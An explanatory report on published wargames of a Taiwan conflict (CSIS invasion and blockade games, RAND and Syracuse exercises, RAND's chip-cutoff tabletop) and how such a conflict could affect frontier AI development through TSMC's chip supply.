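# Wargames and tabletop exercises on a Taiwan conflict and frontier AI development

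## What are these exercises, and how could a Taiwan conflict and AI development affect each other?

A wargame is a simulation in which people make the decisions of opposing sides and the consequences shape their next decisions. A tabletop exercise is a discussion-based simulation in which players respond to a scenario, usually with lighter rules. Armed forces, governments and think tanks use both to study events they cannot safely try out. One of the events they game most often is a war over Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims as its territory. Since the late 2010s, AI safety groups and think tanks have also gamed a race between the United States and China towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is roughly AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, though each exercise defines it differently.

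Few published exercises have covered both a Taiwan conflict and frontier AI development. The two are connected through the supply of computer chips, because factories in Taiwan make most of the chips used in the most capable AI systems.

Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, date games about nuclear catastrophe to the 1960s. In the same decade Herman Kahn, at the US research institute RAND, pioneered scenario analysis, in which planners prepare for several plausible futures instead of one. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also note that much of the knowledge about wargames stays inside the military universities and think tanks that run them, each with its own methods. Two games on the same war can therefore work quite differently, so judging a result requires knowing how the organisers built the game.

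### One turn of a game

Suppose three teams play the United States, China and Taiwan. The organisers open with a scenario in which China's coastguard has begun to stop and inspect ships bound for Taiwan. This is a quarantine, meaning control of shipping by coastguard or customs, presented as law enforcement. A blockade is a military cut-off and an act of war. Each team then decides in private what to do. The Chinese team orders its cutters to turn back natural gas tankers, and the American team sends destroyers to escort the tankers in.

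The next step is adjudication, which settles the result of a player's action by rules, a model, dice or a facilitator's judgement. In this game, an escorted convoy has four chances in six of getting through. The facilitator rolls a two, which is a failure, and announces that a destroyer and a cutter have collided in the dark and no gas has arrived. Under another rule, Taiwan's power stations must then ration electricity, and the island's chip plants run at half output until the next turn. The American team starts turn two with dead sailors, an angry public and fewer chips to divide between its armed forces and its AI companies.

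The organisers imposed the inspections as a scenario input. The collision resulted from the players' choices and a die roll, and another American team might have kept its destroyers at home. The organisers chose the halved chip output when they wrote the rule that ties gas to chips, though it looks like a result of play. Without that rule, the same moves would not have affected AI. Anyone who reads that "the quarantine halved chip production" needs to know whether the figure came from the players or the organisers.

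Published games similarly mix events imposed by the organisers with events created by the players. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, opened its 2021 game on Taiwan's chip industry by imposing a two-month halt at three chip plants, and the teams then planned their responses in one-year turns. CNAS ran the game only once, so its *When the Chips Are Down* (2022) calls the resulting future "merely indicative". In a game at another Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the organisers imposed a Chinese blockade. Feng's *Global instability has rejuvenated demand for table top war games*, for the US broadcaster NPR, reports that a few hours in, the Taiwanese team surprised the other participants with a truce offer that would have opened the island's chip industry to China in return for a promise never to invade. Because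 the blockade was the game's premise, it is not evidence of what China will do, but the truce offer is some evidence, from one group on one day, of what people under that pressure might think of.

A run, which CSIS calls an iteration, is one complete play of a game. Repeated runs with new players help to distinguish typical outcomes from one-off results.

### Why Taiwan matters to AI

Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, depends on compute, the processing capacity that companies use to train and run their systems. Compute comes from specialised chips, whose production spans several countries. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI processors, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them in its plants, known as fabs. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that each processor needs beside it. They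 ship the memory to TSMC, which packages it with the processor. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the chips' smallest features.

Nearly the entire world supply of AI chips passes through TSMC, and most of its facilities are in Taiwan, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research institute Epoch AI. The institute's data on chip parts, *AI Chip Components*, list three production bottlenecks, which are advanced processors, memory, and a packaging process called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity to make advanced processors and essentially controls CoWoS. It does not dominate memory, but memory is of little use to an AI company without processors.

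Taiwan's exact share of chip production depends on which chips one counts. ABC Color's *Taiwán es "indispensable" para las ambiciones de EE.UU. en IA* (2026) reports that Taiwan's foreign minister claimed in November 2026 that the island makes more than 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors and about the same share of AI servers. *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026) gives a lower figure, over 78%, because it counts the whole foundry market, which covers chips of every kind made to other companies' designs. Tung is Taiwan's representative in Singapore, and both he and the foreign minister have an interest in making the island look indispensable. Epoch AI, which has no such interest, similarly finds that nearly all leading-edge AI chips (those made with the most advanced processes) come from TSMC, primarily from Taiwan. The 90% figure is best read as a rough estimate.

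TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona, is the main alternative, but it is still small in late 2026. The one fab producing in volume there makes 4-nanometre chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell AI processors, according to The Daily Upside's *TSMC Considers New Plant in Lone Star State*. (The nanometre figure is a label for the manufacturing process, and a smaller number means a newer one.) Reuters' *TSMC says global chip market to hit US$1.5 trillion by 2030* reported that in May 2026 TSMC expected Arizona's output for the year to be 1.8 times that of 2025, with a proportion of working chips comparable to Taiwan's. That figure doesn't show Arizona's share of world supply, but if the foreign minister's 90% is about right, everywhere outside Taiwan, Arizona included, makes less than a tenth of the most advanced chips.

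Arizona's chipmaking technology also trails Taiwan's. Arizona's second fab should begin volume production of 3-nanometre chips in the third quarter of 2027, whereas Taiwan has made 2-nanometre chips in volume since the end of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks*.

Packaging is a less obvious weakness. According to The Daily Upside, the vast majority of chips made in Arizona travel to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging, and TSMC aims to have that capacity in Arizona by 2029. Until then, a blockade of Taiwan would also cut off most of the AI processors made in Phoenix. A game that treats Arizona's fabs as a secure American supply during a 2027 war is inaccurate unless it also gives players somewhere outside Taiwan to package the chips.

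Construction will change this balance slowly. TSMC has pledged $265 billion for its American sites, enough for 12 chipmaking and packaging facilities (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment*, 2026). President Trump plans to attend the start of work on the fifth phase in Arizona on 4 December (The Korea Times, *Trump heads to Arizona next week for high-stakes expansion*, 2026). But TSMC is building faster in Taiwan, where its chief executive counted 13 fabs and packaging plants in progress in October, against five or six overseas (Observer, *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges*, 2026).

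Forecasts of Taiwan's share of advanced chip production in 2030 differ. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm citing Taiwanese press reports, said Taiwan's economics ministry expected the island to have about 85% of production below 5 nanometres in 2030 and the United States 15%, moving to 80% and 20% by 2036. A month later, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production at Arizona Fab 2* (2026), also citing the Taiwanese press, gave a split of 70% to 30% for processes below 2 nanometres. It would be odd for the newest processes to leave Taiwan faster than the rest, since new processes have so far started there. Both estimates are also older than the latest $100 billion of the American pledge. Even with the higher American share, Taiwan would have more than two thirds of the newest production at the end of the decade, the period in which most games about advanced AI are set.

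After a cut-off, companies could keep using the chips they already own, but they would add less new computing capacity. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading AI chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained with it, so existing data centres would stay useful for some time. The computing capacity that chip designers add each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. At that rate, the capacity added in any nine months roughly equals all the capacity added before, so in a complete nine-month halt the world would miss out on about as much new AI computing capacity as it had already built.

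A halt would affect China too, though probably less. Export controls have pushed Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, into a separate manufacturing chain, and Huawei accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. But Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's total compute, and TSMC would have made most of the advanced ones.

This concentrated supply is also exposed to a Chinese blockade or invasion. China's new amphibious assault ships and mobile piers have improved its ability to carry out either with little warning, according to *Chapter 11* (2025), the Taiwan chapter of a report by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress.

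### The possible links

Crisis coupling is the extent to which a Taiwan crisis changes AI development and its governance, or AI development changes the likelihood or course of a Taiwan crisis. Chips are the best-known link, but there are others. A conflict over Taiwan could affect AI in these ways:

- New AI chips could become scarce or stop arriving, through damage to the fabs, loss of electricity or a halt to shipping. Companies with large stocks of chips would gain on those without.
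- Senior officials could lose weeks or months to the war. A warning from an AI company about a dangerous model would then compete for the president's time with reports of sunk ships.
- Governments could use emergency powers over AI companies, to direct their chips and staff to military work or to take control of them outright. In the United States the Defense Production Act already lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other customers.
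- Companies and officials could drop safety measures, such as long tests before a model's release, once they see each week of delay as a gift to the enemy.
- Agreements between the United States and China on AI could collapse, and with them any inspections or regular contacts between the two governments.

Two links run from AI to Taiwan:

- A government that expects its rival to pull far ahead in AI might attack while it still can. This would be a preventive attack, one made because the attacker expects to be in a worse position later, and Taiwan's fabs would be an obvious target.
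- Armed forces could use AI to interpret intelligence, recommend actions or control weapons. That might change how fast a crisis escalates and how much time leaders have to stop it.

Some of these have opposing effects. A chip shortage slows AI development, while a government that orders companies to hurry and waives their safety tests speeds it up, and the list doesn't show which effect would be larger. A preventive attack could be less tempting if a shortage has already stopped the rival's lead from growing, but the prospect of causing a shortage by attacking the fabs could make it more tempting. Much depends on what particular people would do with incomplete information and little time, so a game is a reasonable way to study these effects, provided its design allows the link in question to occur.

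Of the exercises in the table below, only *Intelligence Rising* lets its players change both the conflict and the technology. It is a tabletop exercise on an AI race in which players act as governments and AI companies. The table marks a subject as "played" if players' decisions can change it during a run, "fixed" if the organisers set it, and "absent" if it has no part in the game. CSIS appears twice because it gamed an invasion of Taiwan and later a blockade. The "Day After" games come from RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, which has run hundreds of them to prepare officials and executives for disruption by advanced AI.

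| Exercise | Taiwan conflict | AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS invasion game | Played, after a fixed start: China invades | Absent |
| CSIS blockade game, as seen by Feng | Played, after a fixed start: China blockades the island | Absent |
| CNAS chip game | Played, below the threshold of war | Absent, though chip output is played |
| *Intelligence Rising*, as described by Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Played: teams can use force over Taiwan | Played |
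| "Day After" AGI games at RAND | Absent from RAND's summary of the games | Fixed, as the source of the crisis |

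## What did the CSIS and RAND games of a Taiwan war find, and what do they leave out about AI?

The most detailed public games of a war over Taiwan are two from CSIS, one on a Chinese invasion, published in January 2023, and one on a blockade, published in July 2025. Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) ran the invasion game 24 times for *The First Battle of the Next War* to study whether an invasion in 2026 would succeed, what would most affect the outcome and what each side would lose. In most runs, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but lost tens of thousands of troops, hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships.

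### How the invasion game works

The players act as military commanders and move counters across a map of the Western Pacific, about five feet by six, divided into hexagons roughly 600 kilometres wide. The game has over 2,500 counters, and one can stand for a squadron of 24 fighters, four submarines or a group of warships. A second map shows Taiwan alone, with hexagons 30 kilometres wide for the fighting on land. Military Times' *In think tank's Taiwan war game, US beats China at high cost* describes a day of play in August 2022, at the end of a week in which retired officers, think-tank experts and government officials took part. One copy of the Pacific map showed the American forces in blue, and another beside it showed the Chinese view of the war in red.

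Each turn covers three and a half days. It opens with ground-launched missile strikes, which China aims mainly at air bases and ships. The players then give their aircraft, ships and submarines orders for the whole turn, and umpires resolve the clashes in a set order, using dice, tables, computer programs and a 70-page rulebook. China lands as many battalions as its surviving ships and aircraft can carry, though supplying the battalions already on the island takes up some of that capacity. The two armies then fight over beaches, ports and roads on the map of Taiwan.

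Most runs lasted about six turns, or three weeks of war, which a group could play in a day. Cancian and colleagues chose long turns to see what happens after both sides have fired their best missiles. Because each turn covers several days, a commander cannot change the second day's orders in response to what happened on the first.

The designers decided results by historical comparison when they had a good one. For example, they used the landings at Normandy, Okinawa and the Falklands to estimate how fast China could land troops. Otherwise, they calculated a probability of kill, the chance that a shot destroys its target, from weapons tests, past attacks and expert estimates.

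Their rule for anti-ship missiles uses both. When Chinese bombers fire supersonic missiles at American warships, the designers expected 15% of the missiles to malfunction, based on the 1991 Gulf War. The ships fire two interceptors at each of the others. Each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting, so the chance that at least one hits is 1 − 0.3², or 91%. Faulty guidance makes 10% of the remaining missiles miss, and jamming and close-range defences stop 70% of those still on course. Multiplying the chances of getting past each stage (0.85 × 0.09 × 0.9 × 0.3) gives each missile about a 2% chance of hitting a ship.

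The designers then allowed for a catastrophic mistake by either side, such as a crew that reacts too late, and turned the result into a table for a 20-sided die. For each salvo of 25 missiles, a roll of six or less means no hits, and a 20 destroys the whole group of ships. With these additions, an average of 7.4% of supersonic missiles hit, so the allowance for mistakes and the rounding into a table affect the result more than the chain of measured probabilities does. In the designers' demonstration, 24 bombers fire 96 missiles at two destroyers and a cruiser. Three missiles get through and put all three ships out of action.

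### Who won, and under which assumptions

A wargame of this kind needs dozens of assumptions, from Japan's policy to the range of a missile. Cancian and colleagues gave each one its most plausible value and called the result the base scenario. In it, Taiwan resists, the United States joins the war at once, and Japan lets American forces fight from bases in Japan and enters the war if China attacks it. They found 25 assumptions that could reasonably take another value. Even two values each would make about 33.5 million combinations, so they played the base scenario three times and changed assumptions in the other runs, usually several at once. They acknowledge that their ranking of which assumptions matter most is therefore partly a judgement, and they warn against treating the numbers from any run as statistical projections.

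In all three runs of the base scenario, China landed troops but could not keep them supplied. American aircraft and submarines and Taiwanese coastal batteries sank about 90% of China's large amphibious ships. In two runs, the troops ashore ran out of supplies within ten days without taking a major city. In the third, they captured the port of Tainan, but American air strikes kept them from using it, and after three weeks they could no longer hold their position.

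The table gives the averages that Cancian and colleagues report for each group of scenarios. The pessimistic scenarios favour China and the optimistic ones favour Taiwan and its partners.

| Scenario | Outcome | Chinese troops ashore at the end | Length of campaign | US combat aircraft lost | US ships lost | Chinese ships lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (3 runs) | Two Chinese defeats, one stalemate leaning against China | 30,000 | 14 days | 270 | 17 | 138 |
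| Pessimistic | Mostly stalemates, three clear Chinese defeats, no clear Chinese success | 43,000 | 21 days | 484 | 14 | 113 |
| Optimistic (2 runs) | Two Chinese defeats | 22,000 | 7 days | 200 | 8 | 129 |
| Taiwan stands alone (1 run) | Chinese victory | 165,000 | 70 days | None | None | 34 |

The designers count 19 runs in the pessimistic group in one place and 18 in another, but the outcomes they list add up to 15. The total of 24 runs works only if the 19 include two extreme runs that they describe separately. Some loss figures also differ by a few per cent between the text and the tables. These discrepancies don't change the pattern, but the counts are too inconsistent to support a precise success rate.

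In one of the two extreme runs, shown in the last row of the table, nobody helped Taiwan. Chinese forces advanced slowly up the island and took Taipei after ten weeks. The designers built the other run, named Ragnarok, to find out what China would need to win against the United States. Japan stayed neutral, which kept American fighters away, and long-range Chinese missiles threatened the American bombers. China won, and the US Navy lost four carriers, 43 cruisers and destroyers, and 15 submarines.

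Cancian and colleagues concluded from all the runs that a successful defence has four conditions. Taiwan must resist. The United States must join within days and with its full strength. It must also be able to fight from its bases in Japan, and have enough long-range anti-ship missiles for aircraft to launch from outside China's air defences.

The missile condition depends partly on whether the JASSM-ER, a missile designed for targets on land, can hit a moving ship, which is unclear from the public record. The United States was due to have about 3,650 of these missiles in 2026, but only about 450 of a related long-range missile built to attack ships, and it used all of the latter within a week in every base run. The base scenario gives the JASSM-ER a limited ability to hit moving ships, and the pessimistic scenarios give it none. When the designers removed this ability and changed nothing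 else, China still lost one run outright, and two others ended in stalemates leaning against it. The main finding therefore holds, but a quick victory depends heavily on the JASSM-ER.

Even the successful defences involved heavy losses. About 90% of the aircraft that the United States, Japan and Taiwan lost were destroyed on the ground, so the quality of the fighters made little difference. The designers estimated that in three weeks the United States would suffer about half as many casualties as in 20 years of war in Iraq and Afghanistan. In the base scenario, China lost about 7,000 troops killed or wounded on land and roughly 15,000 more at sea. Most of the 30,000 still on the island would probably have become prisoners.

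These results are weak evidence about AI because the designers judged each run by whether Taiwan remained autonomous and left damage to its economy out of the score. A run could therefore count as a success even if chip supply collapsed. In the base scenario, Taiwan has no electricity or basic services even after a successful defence. No cargo ship could get through the Chinese forces around the island, and the designers thought China could isolate it for weeks or even months.

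In the stalemates that leaned towards China, Chinese troops held or were about to take Tainan and Kaohsiung, where TSMC has some of its most advanced fabs. American aircraft bombed captured ports and airfields in the same part of the island. The designers' list of main assumptions covers missiles, airports and aircraft shelters but not fabs, so the runs give no estimate of how many fabs would survive.

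### The blockade game

A blockade puts more direct pressure on the chip industry, because Taiwan imports nearly all its energy. Cancian and colleagues (2025) ran 26 games of a blockade for *Lights Out?*. In their scenario, set in 2028, China declares a zone around Taiwan and orders every ship to stop at a Chinese port for inspection before entering. Ships that refuse risk search, seizure or attack. *Lights Out?* uses "blockade" for any such effort, including one by the coastguard alone, which this report calls a quarantine.

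They defined four levels of force for each side:

| Level | China | Taiwan and the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coastguard and maritime militia board and seize ships without opening fire | Taiwan uses force only in and just beyond its own waters |
| 2 | Submarines and mines attack merchant ships outside Taiwan's waters | Taiwan attacks Chinese forces that attack or try to board ships in the zone |
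| 3 | Chinese forces openly attack merchant ships and their escorts in the zone | US forces join the fighting, but only inside the zone |
| 4 | China attacks Taiwan itself, US forces and possibly Japan | US forces strike outside the zone, including in mainland China |

In 21 runs, the designers paired a Chinese escalation level with one for the other side and kept both fixed. They left out pairings so lopsided that the result would be uninteresting. Fixed levels are artificial, since a real blockade would escalate or calm down, but they make it easy to compare what each side gains or loses at each level, and therefore how tempted it would be to go further. In the other five runs, the teams could escalate as they liked.

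Linked models determine what reaches Taiwan. The first works out which merchant ships the United States and Taiwan could use, and when. Another calculates how much cargo gets through. At low levels of force, this depends on whether China finds and intercepts the ships. At higher levels, the players fight battles around convoys. For a wider war, the designers reused the invasion game. A model of Taiwan's economy and society then estimates weekly economic output and living conditions from the cargo that arrives.

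Natural gas ran out after about ten days in every scenario. Without new deliveries, coal lasted seven weeks and oil lasted twenty weeks. Food was not a problem, because Taiwan grows some of its own and has large stocks. The shortage of ships was nearly as serious as the shortage of fuel, because commercial shipping companies would stop sailing to Taiwan as soon as a blockade began. Aircraft, submarines and small boats could deliver only a small part of what the island needs each day.

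Taiwan's own forces could defeat a blockade by coastguard and militia, but not one by submarines and mines, which destroyed 40% of the ships heading for Taiwan even when the island's forces did all they could and the United States sent ammunition. If China used military force, the United States had to fight or accept a surrender on China's terms. When the United States fought, convoys usually kept Taiwan supplied, though often with huge losses.

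Casualties ran into the thousands even at the lower levels of force. At the higher levels, the United States lost hundreds of aircraft and dozens of warships, and Chinese losses were often greater. In most of the five free runs, the teams were reluctant to escalate but answered each step with a slightly larger one. Two of the five ended in a general war, with missiles striking mainland China, Guam and Japan. Five runs are too few to estimate a probability, but the results are a reason not to treat a blockade as the safe option for Beijing.

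A blockade is also a poor first step towards an invasion. Eric Heginbotham, one of the designers, told FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, that China probably has the resources for only one of the two. Either would deplete the forces China needs for the other, and a blockade would give Taiwan and its allies time to prepare.

For the chip industry, the ten-day figure is the most important result. Fabs need an uninterrupted supply of electricity, and Taiwan has shifted its power generation from coal and nuclear towards gas and renewables. Cancian and colleagues advise Taiwan to keep its last nuclear plant open, store more fuel and plan how to allocate scarce imports to the activities that need them most. Under such a plan, officials in Taipei would have to weigh the electricity needs of fabs against those of hospitals and water pumps, and AI companies abroad could at most try to influence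 the decision.

The designers argue that a blockade is worth studying partly because a drop in chip production would affect every country. But they limited their own analysis to the military problem and the immediate material effects on Taiwan, and left the effects on the world economy to a review of earlier studies. Their cargo model therefore tracks goods going into Taiwan, whereas AI companies would be waiting for chips to come out. An airlift too small to keep the power stations running could still carry out many processors, if operators were willing to fly and fabs were still making them. So the designers' low opinion of an airlift does not settle what would happen to chip exports.

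### Why RAND's results were worse for the United States

RAND has also gamed this war many times, and its American side has usually lost. The National Interest's *The Scary War Game Over Taiwan That the U.S. Loses to China* gives an account by David Ochmanek, a RAND analyst and former senior Pentagon official. In it, a Red Team of experts on the Chinese military tries to capture Taiwan with every force available. A Blue Team of American fighter pilots and specialists in cyber, space and missile defence tries to stop it, and generally does badly. Ochmanek told an audience at CNAS in 2019 that Blue loses heavily when it fights China or Russia. Fox News' *Chilling World War III wargames show US forces crushed by Russia* reported that RAND had run dozens of games of such wars, set close to Chinese or Russian territory.

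Senior officers have described Pentagon games in similar terms. General John Hyten, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the American concept for fighting a war had failed miserably in one game, in which Blue lost access to its networks almost immediately. Lieutenant General Clinton Hinote said the Air Force's games had indicated for over a decade that Chinese investments would make the service's preferred way of fighting harder and harder, and that the trend in the games was towards losing faster.

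These remarks leave out nearly everything needed to judge the results. The public does not know which year the games covered, what forces each side had, or whether "losing" meant that Taiwan fell or that American casualties were very heavy. Pentagon games are often set far in the future, sometimes 20 years ahead. RAND has published work on the subject, including *Dire Strait?* (Shlapak, Orletsky and Wilson, 2000), which covers the military side of a confrontation between China and Taiwan but is much older than the games Ochmanek described.

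Cancian and colleagues explain in their report why their results look better for Taiwan than those of the classified games. They had no access to the details of those games and call their explanations informed guesses. Two are convincing. First, many games use short turns and stop after a few days of war, when China has already struck but American reinforcements have not arrived. The CSIS game would also look bleak if it ended after one turn, with Taiwan's navy and most of its air force gone and Chinese troops coming ashore. Second, many games are designed to expose weaknesses rather than to show how a war would likely unfold. Ochmanek has confirmed this for RAND, saying that the games' main purpose is to find American vulnerabilities and that even those the United States loses need not reflect how a real war would go.

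The other explanations are plausible, but they rest on history and general practice, not on evidence from RAND's games. In many classified games, umpires decide results by judgement, so their personal views strongly affect the outcome. Games that calculate results from weapons performance alone may let an invasion proceed too quickly, because they leave out the confusion of landing an army under fire. Planners may also assume an enemy who makes few mistakes. Before the 1991 Gulf War, classified models predicted 20,000 to 30,000 American casualties because they gave Iraqi troops the competence of Soviet ones. The actual number was far lower. A government can also encourage others to overestimate its forces, as the Soviet Union did in the 1950s when it repeatedly flew the same bombers over a parade to make its air force look larger.

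Cancian and colleagues could be too optimistic themselves. They admit that their 70% success rate for interceptors looks high, and they cite an American air-to-air missile that hit 92% of the time in classified tests before the Vietnam War and 13% of the time during it. In their game, though, worse ship defences helped the United States, because China had far more ships exposed to missiles. Their assumption that Taiwan's army would be as competent as China's is a larger worry, because China did better when they made Taiwan's army weaker or slower to react.

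The CSIS game also has an advantage regardless of who is right, because outsiders can check and dispute most of its assumptions. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who played the game, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that an unclassified game allows open discussion of consequences that secrecy normally hides. The game is not fully open, since one of its designers has a security clearance and some models had to stay private until a security review.

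Neither set of games can settle who would win. Brookings (2022), another Washington think tank, points out that two advanced militaries have never fought each other with the full range of modern conventional, space and cyber weapons. It concludes that planners in Washington or Beijing could not be confident of any outcome, even with better models and secret data. But both RAND and CSIS found that the United States would suffer losses unlike any it has seen in decades.

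### Would China invade at all?

Both CSIS games begin after Beijing has decided what to do. In August 2025, 25 experts at Syracuse University spent two days on that decision, planning an attack on Taiwan as if they worked for the Chinese leadership. Most were based in the United States, and they included former officials of the State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA and the British Cabinet Office. About half had expertise in the Chinese military or the Communist Party. In *A Wargame to Take Taiwan, from China’s Perspective* (2025), Michaels and Williams, who designed the exercise, criticise American games for concentrating on ship movements, missile salvos and casualties in an invasion, and for rarely examining the politics behind them.

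The participants mostly debated three plans. China could fire a limited number of missiles at Taiwan and then issue an ultimatum, escalate step by step without attacking American forces, or try to cripple those forces at the start. Before the game, most participants had expected a surprise attack on American bases. Once they had to plan the war from Beijing's side, they saw little sense in starting a war with the United States when it might stay out. Michaels and Williams say that game designers often begin with an attack on American forces because it starts the fighting.

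The plan participants found most plausible combined precise strikes on Taiwan's military with generous surrender terms, including local autonomy and the survival of democratic institutions. They doubted whether anyone in Taiwan would believe such terms after China's crackdown in Hong Kong. They disagreed sharply about a blockade. Some considered it ideal for gradual pressure, and others expected it to bring in the US Navy or get out of control, as it did in two of the free CSIS runs.

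This evidence is weaker than CSIS's evidence on military questions, because it comes from one exercise in which the participants, mostly Americans, imagined Chinese thinking. Michaels and Williams acknowledge that the group may have overcorrected for what it saw as American misunderstandings. The criticism still applies to any forecast based on the invasion game. Cancian and colleagues chose invasion because it would be the most dangerous threat to Taiwan, and never claimed that it was likely. Other organisers have also looked beyond invasion. *Wargames*, from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), covers games held in June 2025 on four ways Xi Jinping might try to force unification.

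The Syracuse plan could affect chip supply quite differently from an invasion. A short campaign against military targets might leave the fabs standing and give Beijing influence over them after a surrender. But nobody played that out, and Michaels and Williams mention neither chips nor AI in their account.

### How the rules keep AI out

In the CSIS invasion game, no team plays a president, a cabinet or an AI company. This excludes several possible links between a Taiwan crisis and AI, such as someone taking control of an AI company or breaking off an AI agreement with China. Cancian and colleagues had good reasons for this. Experts disagreed about whether anyone could defend Taiwan at all, and they thought the policy debate needed an answer to that first. They also wanted to set the political conditions themselves and change them between runs so that they could compare the results.

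Another rule allowed only capabilities that a country had demonstrated or had firm plans to field. Players often came up with imaginative uses of cyberattacks and new systems, but the rule blocked most of them. The American side could cut the power at some Chinese ports and reduce China's landing capacity by 20% for one turn, but it could not shut down the power grid of eastern China. The game excluded attacks on the American homeland or on military command systems. The rule kept players from winning with invented weapons and made sense for a war only three years away, but it also meant that a sudden advance in AI could not affect the fighting. The report does mention AI as a possible substitute for players. The designers cite AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that learned the computer game *StarCraft II*, but say that training a computer to play their own game millions of times would take more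 programmers than a research project can afford.

The game begins after China has decided to invade, so its results can't show whether fear of an American lead in AI would make an attack more likely. It also covers only three or four weeks, which is too short for a chip shortage to slow AI development much, because companies can keep using the chips they have.

The blockade game gives players more political freedom, at least in its five free runs. But every step on its two escalation ladders involves seizing ships or using force, and none of its models or main findings deals with AI companies, data centres or agreements on AI. Players can still bring up chips, as the Taiwanese team did with its truce offer in the game that Feng watched. Both CSIS games also exclude nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Wargaming and Scenarios* page lists a separate game on those, *Confronting Armageddon*. RAND likewise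 covered the loss of Taiwan's chips in a separate exercise. Outsiders can't tell whether any of the classified games includes AI.

The Syracuse exercise came closest to addressing a preventive attack, because its participants argued about when China would act. Some thought it must act within this decade, while the military balance favours it. Others tied the date to Xi's age, or thought China could wait as Taiwan's economy grew more dependent on the mainland. If China believed the United States was about to pull far ahead in AI, it would have a stronger case for acting early, but Michaels and Williams do not report that anyone raised this possibility.

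## What happens in the games when Taiwan's chips are cut off?

Two American exercises, one at RAND and one at CNAS, have focused on chip supply. In both, the American players failed to secure a quick replacement for Taiwan's fabs. Neither exercise measured what a cut-off would do to AI. A simple, rough calculation suggests that AI development would continue in existing data centres, but most of the growth in its computing capacity would stop.

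### RAND's two scenarios

Martin, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, describe a tabletop exercise on how the United States would cope if China took over Taiwan's chip industry or put it out of action. They completed the research in August 2022. The players formed three American teams, one each from the executive branch, Congress and industries that depend on chips. The organisers scripted the actions of China, Taiwan and every other country because they wanted to show the players the problem, which didn't require a live opponent.

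The teams sat apart to imitate the way government and industry work in isolation. At set points in the story, each team received suggested responses, which it was free to ignore, and agreed on a course of action. The teams then met to explain their choices, and the organisers decided whether the actions would have worked.

Both scenarios begin in 2025, when China demands that Taiwan give up self-government. Chinese forces begin inspecting all ships and aircraft entering or leaving the island. Martin and colleagues call this a quarantine, although the armed forces take part. Most goods still get through, but China bans the export of high-end chips to the United States because its military leaders fear that the Americans will use them in new weapons. "High-end" here means logic chips, which process data, with features smaller than 22 nanometres. Taiwan made 41% of them at the time.

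In the peaceful scenario, Taiwan agrees to unification after a year of debate. Chinese troops occupy the island, and officials take over TSMC without interrupting production. China's share of high-end chip production rises from 2% to 43%, and its share of the most advanced chips rises to over 90%. Many Taiwanese engineers then flee, and Western companies stop sharing their designs with the fabs. The players had to decide how to respond to the engineers' departure.

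In the contested scenario, Taiwan rejects unification but tries to avoid a war. It tells its forces to stand down, expels foreign troops and asks the United States not to intervene. It also stops all exports of high-end chips, to appease China without singling out the United States. After the teams respond, China cuts off almost all of Taiwan's fuel imports. Basic services continue, but large factories close and chip production stops. China could reverse this by letting fuel in again. Taiwan threatens to destroy its fabs if China invades. Jared McKinney, who teaches at the US Air War College, and a colleague proposed such a threat in November 2021 to deter an invasion, as McKinney (2024) recalls in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*.

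### Government against industry

In the peaceful scenario, the government teams saw Chinese control of the fabs as a major threat to national security and wanted immediate action to keep China from getting American chip designs. The industry team wanted to carry on as before. Many of its members already did business in China, and they expected hasty American restrictions to hurt them more than a change of owner at TSMC. They also opposed making it easier for Taiwanese engineers to move to the United States, because they wanted the fabs to keep a stable workforce. But they accepted that they would need other suppliers in the long run.

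The contested scenario brought the two sides together. With no chips coming out of Taiwan, the industry team wanted the government to decide who got the remaining supply, a degree of intervention that the United States has not seen since the Second World War. None of the players considered central planning a good solution, so the request shows how few alternatives they could find.

Most players had not realised how much the United States depended on Taiwan. The government teams' first impulse was to ask for more analysis. Some players looked for military responses even in the scenario where Taiwan had agreed to unify. Others suggested stockpiling or recycling chips. Martin and colleagues thought neither would work, because companies design most high-end chips for one product.

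They concluded that the United States would have three options, all of them bad:

- It could accept China's demands and abandon Taiwan's autonomy.
- It could support Taiwan and do without its chips for years, possibly through an economic depression.
- It could go to war with China, which would also disrupt the world economy.

The organisers excluded war, so the players were left with the first two. That choice explains much of the bleak result. The organisers also set Taiwan's output to zero, and they had no Chinese team that might have offered a compromise. Martin and colleagues point out that a chip shortage would hurt China too, because poorer customers abroad would buy fewer Chinese goods, and that much would depend on which side could bear the damage longer. But with nobody playing China, the exercise can't show which side would give in first. The players' reactions, especially the split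 between government and industry, are better evidence, though they come from one particular group of people.

Martin and colleagues estimate that the United States and its allies would need two to five years to build and equip enough fabs to replace Taiwan's. The researchers, not the players, produced this figure, which assumes that machinery, permits and workers cause few delays. They add that training a workforce might take a generation. Experience since then suggests that even five years is optimistic. TSMC was already building its first Arizona fab in early 2022, and in late 2026 that fab is still the only one there in volume production. A government in a depression might speed up construction, but it would also have less money to spend.

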